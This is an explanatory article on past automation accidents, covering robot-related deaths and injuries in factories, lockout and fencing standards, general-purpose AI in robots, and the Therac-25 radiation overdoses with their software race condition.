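# AI in factories, hospitals and warehouses: lessons from past automation accidents

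## Automation accidents and the terms used to describe them

Automation means handing work to machines that run without a person controlling each movement. An automation accident is harm caused by such a machine or by the way people work with it. On June 18, 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, entered an enclosure of robots to clear a sensor fault. One of the machines started up while she was inside, and a robot arm struck and killed her.

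The first known case of a robot killing a person happened at a Ford plant in 1979. When machines took over physical work in the past, what harm did they cause that nobody had planned for, and how did people deal with it? The question is practical again because companies are starting to let general-purpose AI direct robots, medical devices and supply chains. General-purpose AI here means an AI model that people can instruct to do many tasks, without building a new model for each.

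The phrase "nobody had planned for" needs some care, because Ajin had a written procedure for exactly this danger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the company knew for at least two years that its supervisors did not effectively enforce it. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered robot enclosures without following the procedure at least five times in front of their supervisors, and the supervisors did the same on two other occasions. The death was therefore an unintended consequence, meaning a result that the people who set up the work did not aim for, but it was hardly unforeseen.

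The Ajin accident was also a case of operational risk, which is the risk of harm or loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, in running an organisation. The term is useful because it covers more than the machine. A robot that moves when its program restarts may be working correctly. At Ajin, the arrangement that should have prevented the robot from moving failed. An official of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, quoted in the agency's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), blamed shortcuts taken "to minimize downtime and maintain production."

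### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is physical, as when a machine strikes, crushes, burns or overdoses someone. Accidents in factories and warehouses usually harm workers, while those in hospitals more often harm patients, sometimes through a dose of radiation or a drug. Because these cases involve an injured person and an identifiable machine, they tend to be investigated, and they make up most of what people know about automation accidents.

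A machine can also cause harm without touching anyone, when a person misreads its output or trusts it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, discuss AI advisers that answer operators' questions in process plants such as chemical works. An operator might ask such a system for a more profitable way to run the plant and get instructions that make it unsafe. The operator in their example deliberately takes a risk, but one who merely failed to check the advice could create the same danger. They also expect the opposite error, in which operators switch software off the first time it gives a false answer they can't explain, and so lose any protection the software provided.

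Automation can also cause harm by changing the work around the machine. A robot that brings shelves to a worker saves a lot of walking, but it can leave that worker repeating the same reach all day at a pace the robots set. Machines working close to people can also distract them from other hazards or cause mental stress, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research. This harm is easy to miss because it builds up over months, and there may be no single event to investigate.

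Finally, a single fault can disable many machines, sites or safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The best-known recent example is the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which stopped computers in hospitals, factories and freight companies.

Engineers worry about shared causes of failure because they make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose a machine has two safeguards, and each fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if one failure in ten comes from something the safeguards share, such as a power supply or a piece of software, both fail together on roughly one occasion in 10,000 (1/10 × 1/1,000), a hundred times as often. Adding a third copy of the same safeguard would barely help if the shared fault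 disables that one too.

A fix for one of these harms may do nothing to prevent another. A fence stops a robot arm from hitting a passer-by, but it won't slow the pace of work or help an operator who believes a wrong reading.

### The order of protection

Safety engineers have a rough order of preference for dealing with a hazard. The best option is to remove it. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the person, then add warnings, and rely on training last. They prefer the earlier measures because these work even when everyone is tired, rushed or badly managed, while training works only if a person remembers it and has time to act on it.

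The best way to protect workers who clear a factory sensor is to mount it outside the robot's fence, so that nobody has to go in. If that is impossible, the next best option is a gate that cuts the robot's power when it opens, then a warning light, then training workers to shut the robot down before entering.

In a hospital, the hazard might be a pump that can deliver a fatal dose of a concentrated drug. The pharmacy can remove much of the danger by supplying the ward only with a diluted form. A hard limit in the pump guards against a mistyped dose, an alarm warns the nurse, and training covers the remaining risks. A warehouse can prevent most encounters between people and mobile robots by keeping people out of the area where the robots drive. Where people and robots must share the floor, the robots need sensors that stop them before contact. Beepers, floor markings and briefings help a little,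 but nobody should depend on them.

The gate in the factory example is an interlock, a device that physically or electrically prevents a machine from running while a dangerous condition exists. Lockout means cutting a machine's energy supply and locking it off so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is working on it. Lockout is hard to place in the order of protection because the padlock is a physical barrier, but only after somebody has stopped work and fitted it. At Ajin, several people were inside the enclosure when the robot moved, and none of them had fitted a padlock. The court-ordered safety plan, as the U.S. Department of Justice describes it, included a review of the lockout procedures, weekly inspections and an anonymous way to report concerns. These measures are sensible, but they all work by getting people to follow the procedure, not by making it unnecessary.

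Interlocks usually work by putting the machine into a safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. For a welding robot, the safe state is a stop. Stopping a ventilator could kill the patient, so it has to keep running or sound an alarm while someone takes over by hand. A safe state is harder to choose for a two-legged robot, because it may fall on someone nearby if the power goes off.

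Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that the parts of a control system that protect people fail rarely enough and in a safe way. Suppose the target for an interlock is less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. At that limit, a single machine running day and night would have one failure in about 114 years, but a company with 1,000 such machines could have one about every six weeks. A dangerous failure doesn't always cause an injury, since somebody also has to be in the way.

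### What general-purpose AI changes

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer specified. Tan and Hoffmann, who work for the automation company ABB, point out that industrial customers expect hardware and software to run reliably and predictably for five to ten years or longer. They add that AI's output varies and its behaviour over its lifetime is uncertain.

The robots' behaviour varies because they learn it from data. Developers train a general-purpose model on large amounts of data, so an inspector can't read the code to find out how the robot will treat a person who steps in front of it. Many of the new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written or spoken instructions and outputs robot movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a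 tilted table because it doesn't predict that the glass will slide off, even though every movement might be within its limits for speed and force. They also describe a "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation often don't behave as intended in the physical world.

These models are also sold for use on tasks that nobody listed in advance. This complicates functional safety, which normally starts from a list of what the machine will do and what could go wrong each time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives results from the robot maker Figure, whose humanoids completed 56% of their trials at household tasks such as folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The results don't show how many of the failures in the other 44% of trials would have been dangerous.

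Developers can change a model remotely, and one model may serve thousands of sites. The start-up Dream Labs began selling access to a model this way in October 2026. Its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) offers the model over the internet, from $3 an hour, to control robots and perform tasks it was not trained on. A fault in such a model could affect every customer, whatever make of robot they own. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reports a similar arrangement within one company. In 2025, Amazon launched DeepFleet, a single AI model for directing robot traffic across a network of more than 300 sites. Amazon trained it on millions of hours of data from its own warehouses. DeepFleet only handles traffic, so it is not general-purpose in the sense used here, but it illustrates how widely one model can be used.

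Remote updates caused trouble well before AI models ran robots, and Perlo and colleagues concede that "embodied AI", the fashionable name for AI in physical machines, is partly a marketing term. The combination of remote updates and learned behaviour that nobody can fully inspect does seem to be new. Such behaviour is manageable in one machine behind a fence, but harder to manage if it reaches thousands of sites overnight.

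Warehouses appear to be furthest along in deploying AI. In June 2026, Amazon unveiled a version of its Proteus warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, which it planned to deploy in Europe in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In December, the industry site HumanoidMegaHub reported that an Amazon model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was already running on 500 robots.

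Factories are mostly at the pilot stage, but robot manufacturers are preparing for wider use. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that is meant to build more than 10,000 industrial humanoids and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

Hospital robots do narrower work. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses them to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Such errands don't require general-purpose AI. Beth Ripley, an innovation chief at the US veterans' health service, named repair capacity and repeatable performance as barriers to wider use in Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots their own staff can maintain* (2026).

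Announcements in this field deserve some skepticism. The logistics company GXO made headlines in November 2026 with a plan for up to 1,000 humanoid robots, but Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan that depends on trials starting in 2027. Amazon presented a multi-armed warehouse robot called Blue Jay in October 2025 but had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (2025).

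### Why a count of accidents says little

NIOSH researchers identified 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Judging whether that is a lot requires exposure data, which is the number of machines, hours or procedures used to turn an accident count into a rate. If deaths stay level while the number of robots doubles, the rate per robot halves. If robots sit idle half the time, the rate per working hour is twice the rate calculated as if they ran constantly. Counterpoint Research estimates, according to HumanoidMegaHub, that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, but shipment figures don't measure how many hours those robots worked or how close they came to people.

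Even with good exposure data, the choice of what to divide by can change the answer. Moscow tried out six delivery robots in two hospitals in 2026, and the city published unusually detailed figures, which appear in mskagency.ru's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robots in each hospital had hit one person during the three months:

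| | Hospital No. 1 | Hospital No. 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 2,685 | 1,905 |
| Distance driven | 1,682 km | 360 km |
| Imagined collisions | 1 | 1 |
| Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 0.59 | 2.78 |

Hospital No. 15 looks about 1.4 times as dangerous when measured per delivery and 4.7 times as dangerous when measured per distance travelled. Both figures are correct, but distance is probably the better measure if people get hit in corridors, and deliveries if they get hit while unloading.

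Even a pilot in which nobody is hurt provides far too little use to show that a rare accident is rare. If none of the 4,590 deliveries had hurt anyone, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true risk was below about one injury per 1,500 deliveries, using a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials). A busy hospital could make that many deliveries in a few weeks.

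Dividing deaths like Elsea's by robot operating hours would give a poor measure of risk, even if the hours were logged perfectly. A robot behind a fence can run for months without endangering anyone, and the danger arises when someone goes in. A better measure would divide by the number of times people enter while the power is on, but accident statistics don't record that.

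## Industrial robots: deaths inside the safety fence

A fenced robot is most dangerous when someone goes inside the fence, and people usually go in because something has stopped working. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, was killed in January 1979. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*, he had entered the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle used to move goods struck him from behind and crushed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes.

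Accounts of the accident differ. In the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams was fetching a part because the robot was too slow, and its arm hit him on the head. The court's version is probably more reliable, since lawyers on both sides had reasons to check it, but the judges were giving the background to a lawsuit, not reporting an investigation. In both versions, the robot seems to have been doing its normal job with a man in its path. His family claimed that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

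A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million. Levin (1989) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that Litton had paid damages in a settlement and then tried to recover them from Ford. Ten years after the death, the courts were still deciding who should pay. Lawsuits like this one don't produce safety recommendations for other factories, and NIOSH did not investigate a robot death until 1984.

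### The die-casting death of 1984

The 1984 accident is much better documented. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes what a NIOSH team found when it visited the plant about a month after the accident. The paper calls the case the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, although Williams had died more than five years earlier. Government specialists apparently had not heard of his death or did not count it.

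The company made die-cast metal parts, employed about 280 people and had recently put two robots into production. One robot lifted each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

On Saturday, July 21, a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience went within reach of this robot while it was running. Nobody saw him go in. He was carrying an air hose, so several colleagues thought he was clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its program was still driving it along the same path. After hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, the operator of the next machine came to look. Workers could not free the man with the robot's hand-held control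 unit and had to fetch another one from the second robot. He died five days later.

Two horizontal rails and an interlocked gate stood around the robot as safeguards, but they left gaps of 32 inches (81 cm) at one end and 19 inches (48 cm) at the other. Opening the gate would stop the robot, but entering through a gap would not. The company had also installed the steel post as a safeguard, to catch the arm if it swung out of control, but the post created the place where the robot could crush someone.

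Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the major cause may have been the man's own behaviour. He had finished the robot manufacturer's week-long course less than three weeks earlier, and both the course and his colleagues had warned him not to enter while the robot was running. Even so, this seems a harsh judgement when the workplace had a gap wide enough to walk through. Colleagues had seen him inside before, and each time he came out unharmed, he had a little more reason to think the warnings were exaggerated.

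Their recommendations were better than their diagnosis. They wanted a fence that completely enclosed the robot, with interlocked gates and the control panels outside. They advised against using any safety posts and suggested painting the robot's full range of motion on the floor. They also called for refresher training and strict enforcement of the rules. The company replaced its rails with a fence that covered the gaps.

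The paper also summarises four earlier deaths in Japan. One man climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was fully out of its way. In the fourth case, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. The Japanese and American victims were all trained and experienced, and they had all gone in to fix a problem.

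### Forty-one deaths, and how Layne found them

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, so Layne's later study for NIOSH is useful. US death records had no code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions in the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read each match to check that a robot was involved, and found the 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017.

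In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck the person. At least 24 people (58.5%) died during maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths where the type of work is known, 12 happened during unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The typical maintenance victim was therefore doing a small job to get the line running again, as Regina Elsea was at Ajin.

The method probably missed some deaths, as Layne acknowledges. The study could have missed a case if a clerk wrote "machine" instead of "robot". The maintenance figure is also a minimum, because some descriptions were too short to show what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 42.1% of the deaths up to 2004 and in 72.7% of those from 2005 onwards. Fuller descriptions may explain some of this rise, since the share that named the type of robot also rose, from 52.6% to 90.9%. The later maintenance figure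 is probably closer to the truth for both periods.

There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Meanwhile, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, though worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots working in American factories.

### Injuries that people survived

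In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in employers' reports to OSHA of severe injuries, such as amputations and injuries requiring a hospital stay. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites these accidents as evidence of gaps in guarding and in collision-avoidance systems.

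Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related insurance claims in Ohio alone. The total is much larger mainly because a claim can be for a cut or a sprain. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. One was for a death. Claims for six workers who could never work again made up about half of the $8.3 million in costs.

These injuries also happened differently from the deaths. Contact with objects or equipment caused 57.9% of them, but 20.6% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and 10.6% from falls, slips and trips. In nearly a fifth of the claims the robot was not powered, and a better fence would not have helped most of those people.

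The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and they had no count of robots. Ohio had far fewer factory workers in 2020 than in 2001, and 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic. Very large employers tend to insure themselves, so their accidents are mostly missing from the data, and claims from any employer that switched to self-insurance during the period would have dropped out too. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show which safety measures worked, if any.

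Claims by temporary agency staff working in factories are easy to overlook because they are counted under services. Claims in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, while those in services rose slightly, from 6 to 8. But 98 of the 158 service-sector claims came from agency staff working in manufacturing, who faced factory hazards, often with less training and less knowledge of the site.

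### Were three-quarters of the robots really collaborative?

Surprisingly, 75.7% of the claims in the Ohio study involved "collaborative" applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. Taken at face value, this would mean that collaborative robots, or cobots, cause most of the injuries, which would be alarming because manufacturers sell them on the basis that they can work near people without a fence.

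The label "collaborative" almost certainly doesn't mean that. Reviewers assigned it after reading accident descriptions of one to three sentences. Their other options were "autonomous/automatic" and "undetermined", with no separate category for an ordinary industrial robot with a person loading parts into it. Suresh and colleagues list assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as examples of collaborative applications, but conventional robots do all of these too.

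The study's own figures also cast doubt on the "collaborative" label. Reviewers labelled 815 claims collaborative, but they could identify the robot as uncaged in only 336 claims of any kind. So in at least 479 of the collaborative claims (59%), the robot was caged or the description didn't make clear whether it was. The timing is another reason for doubt, because the data begin in 2001, several years before cobots were on general sale, and there were far more manufacturing claims at the start of the period than at the end.

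About three-quarters of the injured people appear to have been working with or close to a robot arm. This figure is of little use in judging whether cobots are more or less dangerous than other robots. For that, investigators would need to record the robot's model and which safeguards were active when the accident happened.

### Fences and the distance they need

To protect people from industrial robots, engineers start with a fence. It works only if it has no gaps and people can't easily reach over or through it. Where workers need to get in, engineers add a gate with an interlock. Where workers need to pass materials in and out all day, engineers often use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something blocks a beam.

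Robots don't stop instantly, so the gate or curtain has to be far enough away that nobody can reach the arm while it is still moving. The current version of the international standard ISO 13855, from 2024, gives the minimum distance, which in simplified form is:

**distance = approach speed × total stopping time + reach allowance**

The total stopping time runs from when the person breaks the beam to when the robot stops, including the delay in the sensor and controls as well as the braking. The calculation uses a hand speed of 2 metres per second, but the standard permits 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when the distance calculated at the higher speed is more than half a metre. The reach allowance is how far a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, it is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The standard also has a term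 for other features of the installation, which is set to zero in this example.

Suppose a robot takes half a second to stop. At the hand speed, the distance comes to 1,128 mm, so the designer may use the lower speed. That gives 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm. The result changes quickly with the stopping time:

| Total stopping time | Distance covered at 1.6 m/s | Reach allowance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
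| 0.3 s | 480 mm | 128 mm | 608 mm |
| 0.5 s | 800 mm | 128 mm | 928 mm |
| 0.8 s | 1,280 mm | 128 mm | 1,408 mm |

Every extra tenth of a second the robot takes to stop moves the curtain, and usually the fence line with it, another 16 cm outwards. This takes up floor space, so a company with a crowded factory has good reason to buy a robot that stops quickly. It also has to keep checking the stopping time. If worn brakes or a heavier load lengthen the stop from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, a curtain that met the standard when it was installed is now 48 cm too close, even though it looks the same.

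A gate that stays locked until the robot has stopped prevents anyone from entering while the arm is moving. But neither the lock nor the calculation protects someone who is already inside when the robot restarts, which is how many of the deaths happened.

### Lockout in practice

Lockout protects people who have to work inside the fence. Workers shut off and padlock every energy supply, release any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and press the start button to check that nothing moves. If several people go in, each fits a padlock and keeps the key, so the machine cannot restart until everyone has come out and removed their lock.

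The difficulty with lockout is the time it takes. Suppose, as an illustration, that a robot jams ten times in an eight-hour shift, and that each jam takes 30 seconds to clear but needs five minutes of locking and unlocking. Following the procedure would take 50 minutes, more than a tenth of the shift. A worker who skipped it would almost always avoid both discipline and injury. This helps explain why so many of the deaths in Layne's study involved unjamming and sensor cleaning, the jobs for which lockout seems most out of proportion.

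In the US, OSHA's lockout regulation exempts minor, routine tasks during normal production, as long as the employer protects the worker effectively in some other way. A worker clearing the same jam for the tenth time that day could easily believe that the exemption applies and forget this condition.

Besides retraining people, companies can move sensors outside the fence and fix whatever causes the jams. They can also fit a gate with a key that the worker must take inside, so that the robot cannot restart until the key is back in the gate. This takes a few seconds and gives much of the protection of a padlock.

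### Working beside a robot that has power

Some work on robots requires the power to be on. A technician teaching a robot a new path, or trying to find out why it drops parts, may have to watch from close up as it moves. Robots therefore have a manual mode, in which they move slowly and only while the technician holds down a switch. On modern control units, the technician must hold this switch in a middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

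Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that nobody had determined a safe slow speed by experiment. The usual limit is now 250 mm per second. If a technician takes half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it starts to brake, and then further as it stops. The technician can often jump back in time, but not if a wall or steel post is behind them.

The newest remedies let people and robots share space during normal work. One method monitors the distance between them, slowing the robot as a person approaches and stopping it before they can touch. It uses the same calculation as the light curtain, but the system has to keep recalculating the distance because the robot and the person are both moving.

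The other method allows contact but limits the force. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016, lists limits for different parts of the body. The limit for clamping a person's chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. A robot that kept to it would still have pushed against the die-casting operator, but with far less force than a stalled hydraulic machine. Such limits restrict how fast a robot can move and how much it can carry, so they don't suit the big arms that weld car bodies. They also don't remove every danger, because an arm that stays within them can still cut someone badly if it is holding a sharp piece of metal.

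### How people and machines defeat the safeguards

The interlock on a safety gate detects only whether the gate is closed, not whether anyone is inside the cell. If a worker steps in and closes the gate behind them, perhaps to keep others out or from habit, the interlock returns to its safe state. Anyone at the panel can then start the robot, if the controls allow it. Closing the gate should therefore never restart the robot by itself. Restarting should require a separate button outside the fence, placed where the operator can see the whole cell. If there is no such place, the cell needs sensors that detect people inside it.

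Automatic restarts have also killed people outside fenced cells. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes the death of a 45-year-old man at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an object in the way. Investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic, outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work and the forks came down on him.

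The manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Without that step, pulling the plastic away made the forklift restart. Schoonover and colleagues recommended that employers put the manufacturer's requirements into their written procedures, train workers in them and carry out spot checks. This is reasonable advice for employers, who can't easily redesign a forklift, but a worker who forgets the emergency stop is still in danger. A forklift that waited for someone to press a button after each obstruction would be slower but much safer.

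On September 21, 2026, a robot that stacked products on pallets crushed a man in his forties at a plant run by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the South Korean food company Ottogi. According to the company's account in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), two workers had gone in to check a fault. One came out, thought the other had also left, and pressed the reset button. The robot started up and caught the second man between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later. One of the Japanese workers in the 1986 paper had died in almost the same way more than 40 years earlier.

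설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, gives a slightly different version. The plant was testing how to load pallets for export when the robot developed a problem. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave, but the man stayed behind to straighten the products on a pallet, and nobody noticed him before the restart. The difference matters for prevention because a worker who thinks he is only tidying boxes may not realise that the robot should be padlocked off first.

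The Ministry of Employment and Labor found that workers had not carried out the lockout and tagging required for repairs and inspections, according to KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026). It also found that the man, who worked for a subcontractor, was normally a forklift driver and had no role in robot maintenance. The police and the ministry were still investigating how he came to be there and whether anyone was supervising the job. Ottogi took the equipment out of use and announced special safety training at all its sites.

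Training might help, but the colleague who pressed the button made an ordinary mistake in believing something that was probably true every other time he had done this job. A personal padlock on the power supply would have kept the reset button from working, and his mistake would have caused only a minute of confusion.

### What changed in 2025

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first full revision since 2011. Its first part covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and its second covers the finished installation, including the tools, fences and controls around the robot. The Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's US trade body, adopted both parts as the American standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

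The revision brought the rules for robots sharing space with people, including those in the 2016 specification, into the standard. It also made the functional safety requirements more explicit, leaving manufacturers less room to interpret how reliable each protective function must be. For the first time, it covered cybersecurity where it affects safety. For example, an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit over a network can disable a safeguard.

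The new text also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". This puts responsibility in the right place, because whether people can safely stand next to a robot depends on its tool, load, speed and surrounding layout. A manufacturer can't guarantee that safety by labelling the robot collaborative. If accident investigators made the same distinction and recorded those details, the next study like Ohio's would be much easier to interpret.

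The revision mainly affects new installations. Industrial robots often run for well over a decade, so many people will keep working around cells designed to the old standard, or around second-hand robots fitted into a space meant for something else, as at the die-casting company in 1984. Industrial mobile robots have separate safety standards, and an international standard that would cover humanoids has been in development. In the United States, R15.06 is voluntary and OSHA has no regulation specific to robots, although its lockout rule applies to them.

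## Therac-25: software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, relied on its software for much of its safety. The gates and padlocks around an industrial robot, by contrast, work no matter what the robot's program does. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Two died of the radiation. A third, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications from the overdose.

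Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of the machines. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown. According to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), Leveson was an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. AECL told Rose that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places but declined to say where.

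### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to high energies. It treated tumours near the skin by directing the electrons at the patient, and deeper tumours by firing them at a target to produce X-rays, which penetrate further.

The electron current was about 100 times as strong in X-ray mode as in electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. In electron mode, magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into place. It also had a third position, called field light, in which a mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to be on in that position.

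The danger was that the machine might fire the X-ray-strength current while the target and filter were out of the beam's path. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL and a French partner, CGR, had built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older design that could run without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and left out some of the protective hardware. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but software read them and determined whether the beam could come on.

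*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), which uses the Therac-25 as a test case for mathematical safety checks, attributes the lack of hardware interlocks to their cost. One programmer wrote the software over several years, adapting some of it from the older Therac-6, which produced only X-rays.

### The six overdoses

On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone oncology center in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during electron treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers said it could not. Two weeks after the treatment, the woman had matching red marks on her chest and back, as though something had burned through her. The physicist later estimated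 that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads (units of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. According to Rose, when Still told other physicists about the case, a caller from AECL warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

On July 26, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a 40-year-old woman's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the same thing happened. After the fifth stop the machine locked itself out. By then the woman had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but had she lived, the radiation damage would have required a hip replacement. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the turntable switches, changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position, and told hospitals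 that this had made the machine safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

Three months after receiving these changes, the machine at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State left red stripes on a woman's hip. Looking for a cause, the staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL wrote back in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones. AECL already knew about the Hamilton injury, and some of its managers must have known about the lawsuit from the woman in Georgia. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The patient survived with scarring and a minor disability.

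On March 21, 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who was trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, said it could not overdose anyone and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An outside engineering firm ruled out a shock, and the center resumed treatment on April 7.

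Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and got the same message. This patient, who had skin cancer on his face, died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the center's physicist, immediately took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found they could produce Malfunction 54 by editing the prescription quickly. The next day, an AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

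The last overdose was at Yakima on January 17, 1987. The operator used the field-light position to check the patient's alignment before a treatment that should have totalled 86 rads. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed P to proceed. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, and his burn had the same striped pattern as the burn in 1985.

None of these hospitals had seen more than two of the injuries. Only AECL was in a position to compare them all, but investigators from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, found that the company had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents.

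### An edit that took less than eight seconds

The Tyler accidents happened like this:

1. The operator typed "x" by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The software treated the prescription as complete and began setting up an X-ray beam.
2. Setting the magnets that steered the beam took about eight seconds. The software was supposed to look for edits throughout this time, but because of a programming error it stopped looking after the first of several short delays.
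3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over. The screen now showed the correct prescription.
4. Another part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam kept its X-ray settings. No part of the program compared the beam with the turntable, so the screen displayed "beam ready".

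Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events finishes first. A slow typist would never have triggered it, but the operator at Tyler was experienced and fast. Most of her patients needed X-rays, so she often typed "x" from habit.

The display made things worse by showing a low reading, because the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose. An operator who saw 6 units out of 202 could reasonably think that the patient needed more.

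### A counter that returned to zero

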